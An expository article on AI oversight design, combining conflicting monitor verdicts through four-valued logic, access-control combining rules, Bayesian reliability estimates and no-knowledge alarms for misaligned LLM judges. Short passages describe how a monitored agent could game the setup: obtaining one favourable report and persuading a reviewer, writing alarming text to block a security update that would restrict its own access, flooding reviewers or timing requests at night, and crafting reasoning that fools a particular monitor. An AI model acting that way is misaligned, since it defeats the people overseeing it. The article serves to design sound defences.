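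Adding a rule for disputes doesn't remove the conflicting orders. Suppose the rule is "if *a* and not-*a*, escalate", where escalating means holding the transfer and passing the case to a person or a stronger check. Arieli's conditional can express this rule, and it fires, but the system is now told to allow, block and escalate the same transfer. The logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, so no new rule can cancel an order that the old rules already support. The designers have to rewrite the first two rules so that they apply only to undisputed claims. They could get a similar effect by making "True only" the sole designated value, which also restores detachment. Neither of the first two rules then fires for a disputed recipient, and someone still has to decide what the system does.

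Adding more truth values doesn't help either. Arieli studied logical bilattices, a large family of systems that can have many more than four values, including values for conclusions reached by default. He proved that if inference is defined as preserving the designated values, all of these systems give exactly the same inferences as the four-valued one. So if *allow* and *block* both follow with four values, they both follow in every one of these systems.

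The two orders are also symmetric, which rules out a class of repairs. The premises are *a*, not-*a*, "if *a* then allow" and "if not-*a* then block". If we replace *a* with not-*a* throughout, swap *allow* and *block*, and simplify "not not-*a*" to *a*, we get the same premises. Middelburg's definition of a logic requires a valid inference to stay valid when we replace its simple claims uniformly. So if *allow* follows from these premises, *block* does too. Any logic that meets this requirement and treats a double negation as equivalent to the original claim must yield both orders or neither.

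Arieli's version of the well-known Nixon puzzle ends in a similar tie. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually doves, Republicans are usually hawks, and nobody is both a dove and a hawk. If the two "usually" rules are written as material conditionals, we can still derive in the system that Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, but we can't derive that he was a hawk or that he was a dove. If the rules use Arieli's conditional instead, we can derive that he was both, and also that he was neither.

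To get a single order, the designers have to treat the two sides differently. They might trust the log more than the agent's written reasoning, or give *block* priority because the company can send a file an hour late but can't recall one it has already sent. Neither reason appears in the monitors' reports about *a*.

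## How a four-valued answer becomes a decision to allow, block or escalate

A condition for releasing the file can have any of four values, but the company's gateway can only send the file, block it, or hold it and escalate the case. The designers have to decide which action each value leads to. Logicians have argued over which values a valid inference should preserve, which is a closely related choice.

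### Exactly True Logic

Belnap-Dunn logic designates two values, True only and Both, so a valid inference from claims that are at least true reaches a conclusion that is at least true. Kapsner and Rivieccio object that people shouldn't trust a claim that some source has denied. In *Nothing but the Truth*, an earlier paper that Kapsner published under the name Pietz, they introduced Exactly True Logic, which keeps Belnap's truth tables but designates a single value, True only.

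Kapsner and Rivieccio give the example of a crude navigation device that runs on a four-valued database. At a crossing it displays three messages: straight ahead is wrong, turning left is wrong, and turning left is correct. "Straight ahead" is False only, "left" is Both and "right" is Neither. One message supports going left but another contradicts it, so left is hardly more attractive than right. They suggest looking for a paper map or asking a pedestrian. Of the four values, True only is the one that would justify making a turn without checking.

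Belnap supported his choice to designate True only and Both by noting that designating True only and Neither, the two values without a report of falsity, makes the same inferences valid. So when the premises of a valid inference in his logic are all True only, the conclusion is True only as well. Exactly True Logic keeps all of Belnap's inferences and adds more. It makes disjunctive syllogism valid again, because if "*A* or *B*" and not-*A* are both True only, then *A* is False only, and by the table for "or", *B* must be True only. Detachment for the material conditional also becomes valid again, so the rule "not flagged, or block" works for every flag that no monitor disputes.

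Explosion also returns, since its four-line proof needs only disjunction introduction and disjunctive syllogism. But the proof can never be applied, because it needs a claim and its negation as premises, and the two are never both exactly true in any record. If *a* is True only, not-*a* is False only. In the file-transfer example *a* is Both, so neither *a* nor not-*a* qualifies as a premise.

This protection depends on which premises the program accepts. If a programmer gives it the two reports about the recipient as plain premises, without checking their values, it will prove that a person approved, just as a classical solver does. It is also risky to pass exactly true claims on to a classical solver. "Or" combines Both and Neither into True only, so with *a* disputed and *h* unreported, all four of these claims are True only:

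- *a* or *h*
- *a* or not-*h*
- not-*a* or *h*
- not-*a* or not-*h*

No assignment of true and false satisfies all four statements, so a classical solver could prove any claim from them. Simple claims and their negations are safe to pass on.

The defects that Kapsner and Rivieccio concede have the same cause. On the company's record, "(*a* and not-*a*) or (*h* and not-*h*)" has the value True only, although it is a disjunction of two contradictions. In Exactly True Logic, each contradiction entails everything, but the disjunction does not. Reasoning by cases therefore fails in general, because a conclusion can follow from *A* and from *B* without following from "*A* or *B*". A store of information can also contain an "or" statement even though adding either half would make the store inconsistent.

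A designer could add a rule that a disjunction of two contradictions entails everything, but a disjunction of three might still not do so. Adding such rules one at a time produces an infinite series of increasingly strong logics. A single rule that infers *B* from "(*A* and not-*A*) or *B*" covers disjunctions of any number of contradictions, but it turns the system into strong Kleene logic.

Some everyday arguments by cases still work. Suppose a file holds customer data or trade secrets, and a material rule for each requires encryption. The "or" statement and both rules are True only, while "customer data" is Both and "trade secrets" is Neither. The first rule then allows only True only or Neither for "encrypt", and the second allows only True only or Both, so "encrypt" must be True only.

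Heinrich Wansing raised the proposal with Belnap in an interview, and Belnap replied, "I just don't have a feeling about that". Wansing then suggested that losing paraconsistency and relevance (the requirement that premises bear on the conclusion) was a drawback, and Belnap answered, "It surely is."

Kapsner and Rivieccio answered in 2023 by separating the mathematics of a logic from the interpretation of its values. A logician looking for a relevant logic has a good mathematical reason to designate Both. But if the values stand for what a computer has been told, the reason to rely on contradictory information has to come from that interpretation, and they know of nobody who has given such a reason.

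There is such a reason for an oversight system, but it applies only to warnings. The navigation example is about permission. If the device had displayed both "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is open", a sensible driver would slow down because the bridge might be closed. A program that reasoned only from exactly true claims would ignore that warning. So "at least true" is the better standard for warnings, while permissions should require "exactly true". The program can apply both standards by evaluating a condition once and reading both bits of the result, because the two logics share their truth tables and differ only over entailment.

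### Nine decision tables

The designers should first phrase every condition so that a report of truth counts in favour of release. "The recipient is authorised" already has this form, while "logging was switched off" becomes not-*l*. True only then leads to allow and False only to block. Both and Neither can each lead to allow, block or escalate, which gives nine possible tables:

| | Neither: allow | Neither: block | Neither: escalate |
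|---|---|---|---|
| **Both: allow** | only an undisputed denial blocks | any favourable report releases | any favourable report releases, silence goes to review |
| **Both: block** | any denial blocks, silence releases | only an undisputed favourable report releases | any denial blocks, silence goes to review |
| **Both: escalate** | disputes go to review, silence releases | disputes go to review, silence blocks | disputes and silence both go to review |

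A reasonable minimum requirement is that one favourable report should not be enough to release an action that another monitor has flagged. A flagged action starts at False only, and a favourable report moves it to Both. If Both leads to allow, that one report releases the action. The requirement therefore rules out the top row and leaves six tables.

The requirement doesn't determine what to do when the answer is Neither. Allowing an action on Neither makes sense when monitors report only problems, as a virus scanner does, because nearly every harmless action then gets that answer. For *h* it would be a mistake, because the file would leave without anyone having asked whether a person approved. An agent that could crash a monitor could also use the resulting silence to get the file out. The company can use different tables for different conditions.

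Even when Both and Neither lead to escalation, they call for different work. *h* is Neither, so one more report could settle it. The program can ask the manager, or restart a monitor that has crashed. No further report can settle *a*, because Both is at the top of the information order. *a* would stay Both even if ten more monitors agreed with the log. Someone has to compare the log with the contract and set one report aside. That person needs access to both monitors' evidence and the authority to overrule one of them. If the review queue labels the two kinds of case "uncertain", the reviewer first has to find out which kind each one is.

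The program should also look up an action for each condition separately. Suppose the company requires *a*, *h* and not-*l* together. Joining Both and Neither with "and" gives False only, so a program that looked up an action for the value of the whole would block the file without any inquiry. The program can instead combine the actions for the separate conditions, taking the most cautious one for "and" and the least cautious one for "or". With the bottom-right table, *a* and *h* each give escalate and not-*l* gives allow, so the file waits while a reviewer checks the contract and the program asks the manager about approval. These rules match the truth tables of strong Kleene logic, with escalate as the undecided value. The system can drop the difference between Both and Neither at this point because the record still contains it.

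### What access-control languages already do

Programs that control access to files and databases have had to combine conflicting verdicts for years. Several policies may cover the same request, and one may permit it while another denies it and a third doesn't apply. XACML, a widely used standard language for such policies, makes the author choose a rule for combining them. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, set out four of these rules step by step. Margheri, Masi and colleagues (2016), in *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies*, add two consensus rules, the weaker of which is the last in this table. If we treat each monitor as a policy that permits or denies the transfer according to its report on *a*, the rules give these results:

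| Rule | How it works | Result for the disputed recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | one denial is enough to deny | deny |
| Permit overrides | one permission is enough to permit | permit |
| First applicable | the first policy on the list that applies decides | permit if the log comes first, deny if the agent's reasoning does |
| Only one applicable | more than one applicable policy counts as an error | indeterminate |
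| Weak consensus | permit if some policy permits and none denies, and the reverse for deny | indeterminate |

The permit-overrides rule fails the minimum requirement. The first-applicable rule fails it whenever the favourable monitor is higher on the list, although a company with good reason to trust the log more than the agent's reasoning may want that behaviour.

If no policy applies, all five rules return "not applicable", and another component, which Margheri and colleagues call the enforcement point, has to decide what happens. It can be deny-biased, permit-biased, or set to pass on the answer unchanged. Their example is a European system for electronic prescriptions, in which doctors may write prescriptions and pharmacists may only read them. The first version of the policy lists only what each group may do. When a pharmacist tries to write a prescription, no rule applies, so a permit-biased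 enforcement point would allow it. The fix is to make denial the default within the policy.

A permit-biased enforcement point can reverse a denial. Policies can attach mandatory duties to a decision, such as telling a patient about an unauthorised attempt to see their data. The denial then takes effect only if the system carries out those duties, so if the message to the patient fails, the request goes through.

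XACML also distinguishes a crash from silence, a difference that a two-bit record can't represent. When a rule fails with an error, XACML 3.0 keeps track of which answers the rule could have given. Under deny overrides, if one rule permits and the failed rule could only have denied, the result is indeterminate. If the failed rule could only have permitted, the permission stands. A system that applied this to monitors would wait for a crashed monitor only when its report could have changed the decision.

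*History-sensitive versus future-sensitive approaches to security in distributed systems* (Hernandez and Nielson, 2010) uses one of the nine tables directly. Its system takes the union of the policies of the two locations involved in a data transfer, then grants the request if the result is True only or Neither. One denial is therefore enough to block a request, and a request is granted if neither policy gives an answer. The paper uses this system to enforce a classic security model in which information must not flow from a higher security level to a lower one. Eight small policies each check one part of the model, and together they deny a request exactly when it would break the model. Letting one denial block a request works well here because each policy compares security levels that the system has on record, whereas a monitor that judges an agent's behavior can be wrong.

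Bruns and Huth's policy language PBel, based on Belnap's logic, has four answers: grant, deny, no applicable policy, and conflict. A policy can return conflict as its answer and leave a later policy to resolve it. Ramli and colleagues describe an overwriting operator in PBel that replaces one chosen value with another and leaves the others unchanged. Replacing both conflict and no applicable policy with deny turns every answer into either grant or deny. Ramli and colleagues criticise Bruns and Huth for also using the conflict value for errors, because a failed rule that could only have denied provides no support for permission.

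Any formula built from *a* alone with the "and", "or" and "not" of Belnap-Dunn logic has the value Both when *a* is Both. Turning a dispute into a definite allow or block therefore requires an operation from outside the logic, such as the overwriting operator.

Crampton and Williams (2017), in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*, compare policy languages by the decision functions they can express. A decision function assigns a final answer to every combination of answers from the individual policies. XACML has twelve ways of combining two policies but can't express every decision function, so a policy author may have to settle for an approximation of the intended policy. PBel can express them all with three operators, but it has no normal form, which is a standard pattern for writing a formula straight from a table. Crampton and Williams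 define a different set of three operators that does have a normal form. The policy author fills in a table, and a program of under 150 lines turns it into a policy.

In the example, a table with five rows combines the answers of three policies. If the first permits and the other two deny, the result is conflict, and if the first two permit and the third denies, the result is permit. With four possible answers each, three policies have 64 combinations, and the 59 missing from the table return "not applicable". The enforcement point then applies its default, even if a row was left out by mistake, which is another reason not to make that default a permission.

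### Four tables checked by computer

Kato (2026), in *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, studies the four tables that remain if escalation is not an option. The model describes conflicts between decision-makers, such as nations, whose information about one another's options may be contradictory or missing. Each table turns out to depend on a simple test of the two bits:

| Kato's name | Both | Neither | Allows when the claim is |
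|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | block | block | told true and not told false |
| Precautionary | allow | block | told true |
| Contradiction-averse | block | allow | not told false |
| Optimistic | allow | allow | told true, or not told false |

Kato used the proof assistant Lean to prove that all four tables respect the truth order, meaning that a table that allows an action at one value also allows it at every higher value. The original framework had instead required that an action allowed on some record stay allowed when more reports arrive. Using Lean, Kato refuted this for three of the tables and proved it for the precautionary one. That table depends only on the "told true" bit, which new reports never clear. It also lets one favourable report release a flagged action. An oversight system that acts on late warnings must let them overturn an earlier decision to allow.

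The name "precautionary" fits Kato's subject better than it fits AI monitoring. In Kato's worked example, intelligence reports conflict over whether nation B is able to escalate. The precautionary table counts the ability as real, so the analyst plans for it. The conservative table drops it, and mutual restraint then looks stable partly because the analysis omits the disputed threat. But the precautionary table would also count a disputed permission as real, which can be reckless, so designers should choose a table by what the claim means rather than by the table's name.

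Kato also proves a safety theorem, which excludes the catastrophic states and every state from which a single move leads to one. If everyone stays within the remaining states, nobody can reach a catastrophe. The proof is on paper and not yet in Lean. The theorem is close to true by definition, since all the difficulty lies in getting everyone to stay within those states. For an AI agent, the gateway would already have to recognise and block every move that leaves them.

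### What one faulty monitor can do

Because the record accepts every report, a single faulty monitor can put any claim that others have reported on at Both. The damage depends on what Both leads to:

| Faulty report | Change in value | If Both leads to block | If Both leads to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of a sound action | True only to Both | allow becomes block | allow becomes escalate |
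| Approval of a flagged action | False only to Both | stays blocked | block becomes escalate |
| Approval where others are silent | Neither to True only | released | released |

If Both leads to block, a monitor that denies everything, perhaps because of a bad update, can veto everything the company's agents do. If Both leads to escalate, that monitor can delay actions but can't block them by itself. However, a faulty approval can then turn another monitor's block into an escalation, leaving the outcome to a reviewer who may be tired or may believe the agent's explanation. Which error is worse depends partly on how many cases reach the reviewers.

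An agent can exploit either setting through the text that Monitor 2 reads. If disputes go to a reviewer, the agent can get a flagged file out by obtaining a favourable report from Monitor 2 and persuading the reviewer. Blocking disputes prevents this, but it lets the agent stop an action by causing a single denial. For example, the agent could block a security update that would restrict its own access by writing something alarming about the update.

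None of the nine tables helps with the last row. If no other monitor has reported on *h*, a single mistaken report that a person approved makes *h* True only, which always leads to allow. The minimum requirement protects only actions that some monitor has flagged. The designers could ask for a second favourable report for important conditions, but they would have to count reports, and they can't do that with two bits.

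### When the action cannot wait

Escalation works best when holding an action does little harm. A file transfer can usually wait an hour. But suppose an agent asks to disconnect a server because an intruder appears to be copying the customer database. One monitor reports that the intrusion is real, and another reports that the traffic is a routine backup. If the intrusion is real, the copying continues until a reviewer answers, so holding the request has the same effect as blocking it during that time. If the traffic is a backup, disconnecting the server interrupts the company's work unnecessarily.

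Every escalation therefore needs a deadline and a default action for when nobody answers in time. Once the deadline passes, the escalate cells become allow or block, and the system is using one of Kato's four tables whether or not the designers chose it. If the default for Both is allow, the minimum requirement fails, because one favourable report moves a flagged action from block to escalate, and the action is then allowed if no reviewer answers in time. An agent that can choose when to make its request could make it at three in the morning, or send so many disputed requests that the reviewers fall behind.

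Blocking isn't always the safe default either, as both the intrusion and Kato's example of two nations show. Nation A can respond to an escalation by B with one of its own, and this threat deters B. But A's response would bring both nations within one move of nuclear war, so the safety theorem's restriction removes that option. On the tables that count B's disputed ability as real, nothing then deters B from escalating.

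Some actions can be allowed in part. The gateway could cut the server's outside connections and leave the internal ones, or send the file with the customer data removed. Hernandez and Nielson's system doesn't have this option. When it denies a request, it ends the process that made it. If an action is easy to undo, the program can require a backup before allowing it, much as a deny-biased enforcement point permits a request only after the system has carried out the attached duties.

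For the remaining cases, the designers have to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the denial is correct, *S* the loss from allowing an action that should have been stopped, and *H* the loss from stopping one that should have gone ahead. Blocking has the lower expected loss when *pS* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*S* + *H*). If wrongly sending a file is 99 times as harmful as wrongly holding it, the gateway should hold the file whenever the denial has more than a 1% chance of being right. For the server, the two losses may be about equal, and the default then depends on which monitor is more likely to be right, which the value Both does not indicate.

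## Number, reliability and independence of the monitors

The value Both doesn't show how many monitors are on each side, which monitor is more likely to be right, or whether the monitors reached their verdicts independently.

### Nine against one

Suppose ten monitors report on whether a recipient is authorised. If nine report true and one reports false, both bits are 1 and the value is Both. A five-to-five split also gives Both, so any operation on the four values gives the same result for a nine-to-one majority as for a tie. Hernandez (2012), in *Globally reasoning about localised security policies in distributed systems*, uses Belnap's logic to combine security policies but warns that it is the wrong choice for anyone who wants the policies to vote.

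The warning is correct for the merged value. If the system keeps each monitor's value separately, "and" and "or" are enough to express a majority. With three monitors, the formula "(*m*₁ and *m*₂) or (*m*₁ and *m*₃) or (*m*₂ and *m*₃)" is True whenever at least two of the three values are. But with nine monitors the formula has to list all 126 groups of five, and it has to change whenever the company adds a monitor. It is easier to store the number of reports that a claim is true and the number that it is false.

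A repeated message makes the count too high but doesn't change the union. To count correctly, the system has to store each report with the monitor's name, which it already has to do to handle corrections.

Ignoring repeated reports can also be an advantage. If nine of the ten monitors are copies of one language model given the same log and prompt, their reports are closer to one independent report than to nine, and a score of nine to one exaggerates the evidence.

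### More monitors, more disputes

Let the claim be "this action is safe", so that a monitor clears an action by reporting the claim true and flags it by reporting the claim false. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, and the monitors make these mistakes independently. With *n* monitors, the chance that all of them clear a harmless action is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that all of them flag it is 0.02ⁿ. They split on the rest, so the claim gets the value Both with probability

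1 − 0.98ⁿ − 0.02ⁿ.

To see what this does to the meaning of Both, suppose also that each monitor independently catches 90% of harmful actions, and that 1% of all actions are harmful:

| Monitors | Split on harmless actions | Split on harmful actions | Chance of harm when the value is Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 27% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.5% | 1.6% |

With 50 monitors, a disputed action is hardly more likely to be harmful than an action picked at random, because the two bits are the same for one flag as for 45. On average, one of the 50 monitors flags a harmless action and 45 flag a harmful one, so counting the flags would separate the two kinds almost perfectly.

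Adding monitors makes the undisputed values more reliable, since a harmful action has almost no chance of getting past 50 independent monitors without a flag. But only 36% of harmless actions would then be undisputed. If disputes go to reviewers, 10,000 harmless actions a day would give them about 6,400 cases to read. A company that wants to use many monitors therefore has to store more than the two bits, or limit which monitors may report on each claim.

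### Which monitor raised the alarm

Counts aren't enough when some monitors are better than others. Suppose Monitor A catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, while Monitor B catches 60% and wrongly flags 20%. Again 1% of actions are harmful, and for now the two monitors make their errors independently. Among 10,000 actions we would expect:

| Monitor A | Monitor B | Value of "safe" | Actions | Harmful | Chance of harm |
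|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | False only | 94 | 54 | 58% |
| flags | clears | Both | 194 | 36 | 18.5% |
| clears | flags | Both | 1,946 | 6 | 0.3% |
| clears | clears | True only | 7,766 | 4 | 0.05% |

The two middle rows have the same truth value and the same one-against-one split between monitors, but harm is about 60 times as likely in the first as in the second.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule in odds form. Before any report, the odds of harm are 1 to 99. Monitor A flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by 45. Monitor B clears 40% of harmful actions and 80% of harmless ones, so its clearance halves them. The odds become 22.5 to 99, a probability of 18.5%. If Monitor A clears the action and Monitor B flags it, A's clearance divides the odds by nearly ten and B's flag only triples them.

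With the 1% cut-off from the earlier file example, the gateway should hold every action that Monitor A flags and allow the rest, even those that Monitor B flags. It would then hold 288 actions, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

A program that receives only the four values can't separate the middle rows. Together they contain 2,141 actions, of which 42, or about 2%, are harmful. That is above the cut-off, so the program holds all of them. In total it holds 2,234 actions, nearly eight times as many as a program given the two monitors' names and error rates, and stops six more harmful ones. If each wrongly held action counts as a loss of 1 and each harmful action that gets through counts as a loss of 99, the total loss is about 2,530 with the four values and about 1,190 with the names and error rates.

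Somebody has to estimate the error rates the designers need from past cases in which the truth came out. Rates from ordinary traffic may be wrong for an agent that is trying to deceive a particular monitor. If the agent has learned to write reasoning that passes Monitor A, a clearance from that monitor no longer divides the odds by ten.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose two monitors are both as good as Monitor A and both flag an action. If their errors are independent, the chance that the action is harmful is 95%. If the second monitor is a copy of the first and always gives the same verdict, its flag adds no information, and the chance is 31%. When both clear an action, the chance that it is harmful is about one in 10,000 for independent monitors and one in 1,000 for copies.

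Monitors that aren't copies of one another can still make the same mistakes. In the file-transfer example, a mislabelled file would mislead both Monitor 1 and Monitor 3. A lie in the agent's written reasoning could mislead two different language models that read it. Shared errors also make disputes rarer, so the percentages for 3, 10 and 50 monitors would be lower in practice. A record with few disputes may come from accurate monitors or from monitors that make the same errors.

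### Degrees of support for and against

Logicians have also tried to replace the four values with numbers. Classical probability needs only one number for each claim, because the chance that a claim is false is 1 minus the chance that it is true. *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) instead gives a claim and its negation separate degrees of support, which need not add up to 1.

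Their model starts from a set of possible four-valued records and gives each record a probability. The support for a claim is the total probability of the records on which it is told true. We can use a company's past transfers as an illustration. Suppose that in 100 of them, "the recipient is authorised" had these values:

| Value | Transfers | Klein and colleagues' term | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
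| True only | 50 | pure belief | 0.50 |
| False only | 10 | pure disbelief | 0.10 |
| Neither | 15 | uncertainty | 0.15 |
| Both | 25 | conflict | 0.25 |

The support for *a* is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the support for not-*a* is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. They add up to 1.10. Three axioms govern such numbers:

- Support is always between 0 and 1.
- If *A* entails *B* in Belnap-Dunn logic, *B* has at least as much support as *A*.
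- The support for "*A* and *B*" plus the support for "*A* or *B*" equals the support for *A* plus the support for *B*.

In the example, "*a* and not-*a*" has support 0.25 and "*a* or not-*a*" has support 0.85, and these also add up to 1.10. No axiom requires a tautology to have support 1, and giving every claim support 0.5 would satisfy all three. Klein and colleagues prove that the axioms are complete, meaning that any assignment of numbers satisfying them comes from some set of weighted records.

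The system has to store the support for "*a* and not-*a*" as well as the support for *a* and the support for not-*a*, because the last two values alone don't determine the four degrees. For example, support of 0.75 for *a* and 0.35 for not-*a* would fit any amount of conflict from 0.10 to 0.35.

J. Michael Dunn proposed an earlier version in 2010 that assigns the same four degrees but calculates the degrees of an "and" statement from those of its parts. For instance, the pure belief in "*A* and *B*" is the pure belief in *A* times the pure belief in *B*. Klein and colleagues object that this treats all claims as independent. Suppose half of all recipients are on the partner list, and the same half have a valid contract. The chance that a recipient meets both conditions is then 0.5, but multiplication gives 0.25. Dubois raised a similar objection to the four-valued tables.

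Without the assumption of independence, learning about one claim can change the support for another. Learning that *a* is told true leaves only the 75 transfers in which that was so. In 25 of them *a* was also told false, so the support for not-*a* becomes one third, whereas in classical probability it would be zero.

The numbers describe reports, however, so a support of 0.75 doesn't mean that the recipient has a 75% chance of being authorised. To convert support into a probability, the company would need to know how often its monitors are right.

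Klein and colleagues also give several rules for combining two sources. Suppose one monitor gives *a* a support of 0.9 and not-*a* a support of 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8:

| Rule | How it works | Support for *a* | Support for not-*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | equal weight to each source | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Credulous | the higher figure for both | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cautious | the lower figure for both | 0.2 | 0.1 |
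| Optimist | the higher figure for, the lower against | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pessimist | the lower figure for, the higher against | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If every source reports only 0 or 1, the credulous rule is the same as taking the union of the reports. It has the same weakness as the two-bit record, because one source that reports full conflict makes the result full conflict whatever the others report. It also ignores how many monitors agree, since nine monitors that each report 0.9 have the same maximum as one. Only the average depends on how many monitors are on each side, but it counts nine copies of one monitor as nine separate monitors. An average also never exceeds its highest input, but two independent alarms should make us more confident than either one alone.

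Klein and colleagues suggest the pessimist rule for testing the safety of a new drug, where wrongly declaring the drug safe is much worse than wrongly rejecting it. For the same reason, the rule would suit decisions about whether to permit sending a file. But it returns two numbers, so the designers still have to decide how much support for *a*, and how little against it, is enough to release the file.

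### Belief functions over the four values

*Describing and Quantifying Contradiction between Pieces of Evidence via Belnap Dunn Logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2023) starts from Dempster-Shafer theory, which handles evidence that doesn't settle every question. A source spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities. A monitor that is 80% certain an action is safe can put 0.8 on "safe" and leave 0.2 on "safe or not", without dividing the 0.2 between "safe" and "not safe". The belief in a claim is the total weight on sets that guarantee it, here 0.8, and its plausibility is the total weight on sets that don't rule it out, here 1.

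The theory's standard way of combining two sources, Dempster's rule, multiplies their weights. If two possibilities are incompatible, the rule discards their product and scales up the rest. Bílková and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which two doctors assess a patient who has exactly one of three diseases, *a*, *b* or *c*. The first doctor gives *a* a weight of 0.9 and *b* 0.1. The second gives *c* 0.9 and *b* 0.1. The only disease that both doctors allow is *b*, with a product of 0.01, so after scaling the rule makes *b* certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Lotfi Zadeh had already criticised the rule for giving strange results when unreliable sources conflict strongly.

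Over Belnap-Dunn logic, two opposed reports about a disease are compatible, because the disease can have the value Both. The rule no longer throws their product away:

| Disease | Support for | Support against | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| *b* | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| *c* | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The table shows that the evidence for *a* and *c* is strong but entirely contradicted, and there is little evidence for *b*. Bílková and colleagues sensibly conclude that further investigation may be necessary. This conclusion is more specific than the four-valued result, in which all three diseases would have the value Both.

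They also derive upper and lower limits for ordinary probabilities. One of their methods counts only evidence that nothing contradicts. For the doctors, it puts the probability of *b* between 1% and 19%, and the probabilities of *a* and *c* each between 0 and 90%. A gateway could compare such limits with the cut-off above which holding a file is better. It should hold the file if both limits are above the cut-off and release it if both are below. But the range widens as the sources conflict more, and a range from 0 to 90% contains almost any cut-off a company might choose. The method therefore gives a clear answer mostly in cases that were already easy to decide.

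An advantage of the rule is that nobody has to estimate how reliable each doctor is. But because it multiplies their weights, the rule treats their opinions as independent, so two doctors who copied the same mistaken test result would count as two independent sources.

Borja Macías and colleagues extend Klein and colleagues' four degrees to six by dividing pure belief and pure disbelief each into a reliable and an unreliable part. Suppose the company had checked a signed contract to settle 20 of the 50 past transfers in which *a* was True only. Reliable belief would be 0.20 and unreliable belief 0.30. This helps a reviewer decide what to check next, because it separates claims the company has settled from claims that no monitor has happened to dispute. But "reliable" describes the reasoner's attitude to a claim, not how often a monitor is right, so it can't replace the error rates for Monitors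 A and B.

### Proving that some monitor is unreliable

Estimating a monitor's error rate normally requires cases where someone knows the truth, but disagreements between monitors give some information about error rates even without such cases. If two monitors disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 actions, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one of them has made 15 or more.

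Even the two-bit record supports a weak version of this argument. Suppose three monitors have reported on 100 claims, and 30 of the claims are Both. Each of those claims required at least one error, so one of the monitors has made at least ten. (This assumes that they all meant the same thing by each claim, and that no claim changed from true to false in between.)

Total accuracy is a poor standard when harm is rare, because a monitor that never flags anything is right about 99% of actions if 1% are harmful. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) therefore sets a separate minimum for each kind of case. Suppose each monitor must catch more than 90% of harmful actions and clear more than 90% of harmless ones. If one monitor flags 30 of 100 actions and the other flags 5 of the same 100, at least one fails this standard, because the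 first could meet it only if at least 23 actions were harmful and the second only if at most 5 were.

If the first monitor meets the standard, fewer than ten of its flags are false alarms, so more than 20 of the actions are harmful. If the second meets the standard, its five flags include more than 90% of the harmful actions, so at most five are harmful. These conclusions can't both be true, so at least one monitor falls short of the standard. We can tell this without knowing whether any particular action was harmful.

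If two monitors both meet the required accuracy *t*, the numbers of actions they flag differ by less than (1 − *t*)*N*, where *N* is the total number of actions. This is because, if *H* actions are harmful, each monitor flags more than *tH* actions (unless none are harmful) and fewer than *H* + (1 − *t*)(*N* − *H*) (unless all are harmful). With a standard of 90% and 100 actions, a difference of ten or more therefore proves that at least one monitor fails the standard.

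*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the method to any number of possible answers and turns it into a linear program, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are how many items of each true kind a judge put under each label. These counts must be whole numbers, and the counts for each label must add up to the number of times the judge used it. For a judge that labels ten items with one of two labels, there are 286 possible combinations of scores and answer keys. If the judge used the first label four times and the second six times, only 35 remain.

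Nobody knows the answer key, so the program tries every possible number of items of each kind. If no answer key allows all the judges to meet the required accuracy, the program raises an alarm.

Corrada-Emmanuel tried this on 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two language models' answers and choose the first, the second or a tie. The judges were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. One judge chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, and the other chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. There are 351 possible answer keys, counting only how many items have each answer. None of them lets both judges score above 46% on all three kinds of item, so an alarm set at any higher level would go off. When the majority vote of human experts is used as the answer key, one judge was right on only 14% of the ties, so the proof was correct but gave only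 a loose limit on how bad the worse judge was.

Comparing totals can also miss disagreement. Suppose two monitors each flag 10 of 100 actions, but never the same ones. Their totals match, so the comparison raises no alarm. But if each monitor catches more than 90% of the harmful actions, their flags must overlap on more than 80% of those actions. Their flags never overlap, so if both monitors meet the standard, none of the actions can be harmful. Each has then wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless actions, which fails the standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a second set of equations that uses these item-by-item comparisons.

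The alarm has no false positives, provided that every item has a correct answer. It can't identify which judge is at fault, because that may depend on the unknown answer key. Its most practical use in an oversight system is to check the monitors over weeks of traffic. It can show that the company shouldn't trust the error rates it has been using, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular file should leave.

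### When the monitors agree

If two monitors give the same verdict on all 100 actions, the method can't rule out any score for them, from all wrong to all right. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues accept that their alarm can't detect monitors that all fail in the same way. They recommend using enough monitors that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once, but this helps only if the added monitors fail for different reasons.

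In Corrada-Emmanuel's published counts for MT-Bench, the two judges gave the same grade on 16 of the 25 items. Combined with the tables of each judge's right and wrong grades, these counts imply that five of the 16 shared grades contradicted the experts' majority. We would expect about two if the judges had made their errors independently, at the rates each showed for each kind of item.

The sample is small, only one of the two judges was a language model, and the experts' vote may be wrong on some items. Still, nearly a third of the grades the judges agreed on were wrong by the experts' standard, and comparing the two judges could not have revealed any of these errors.

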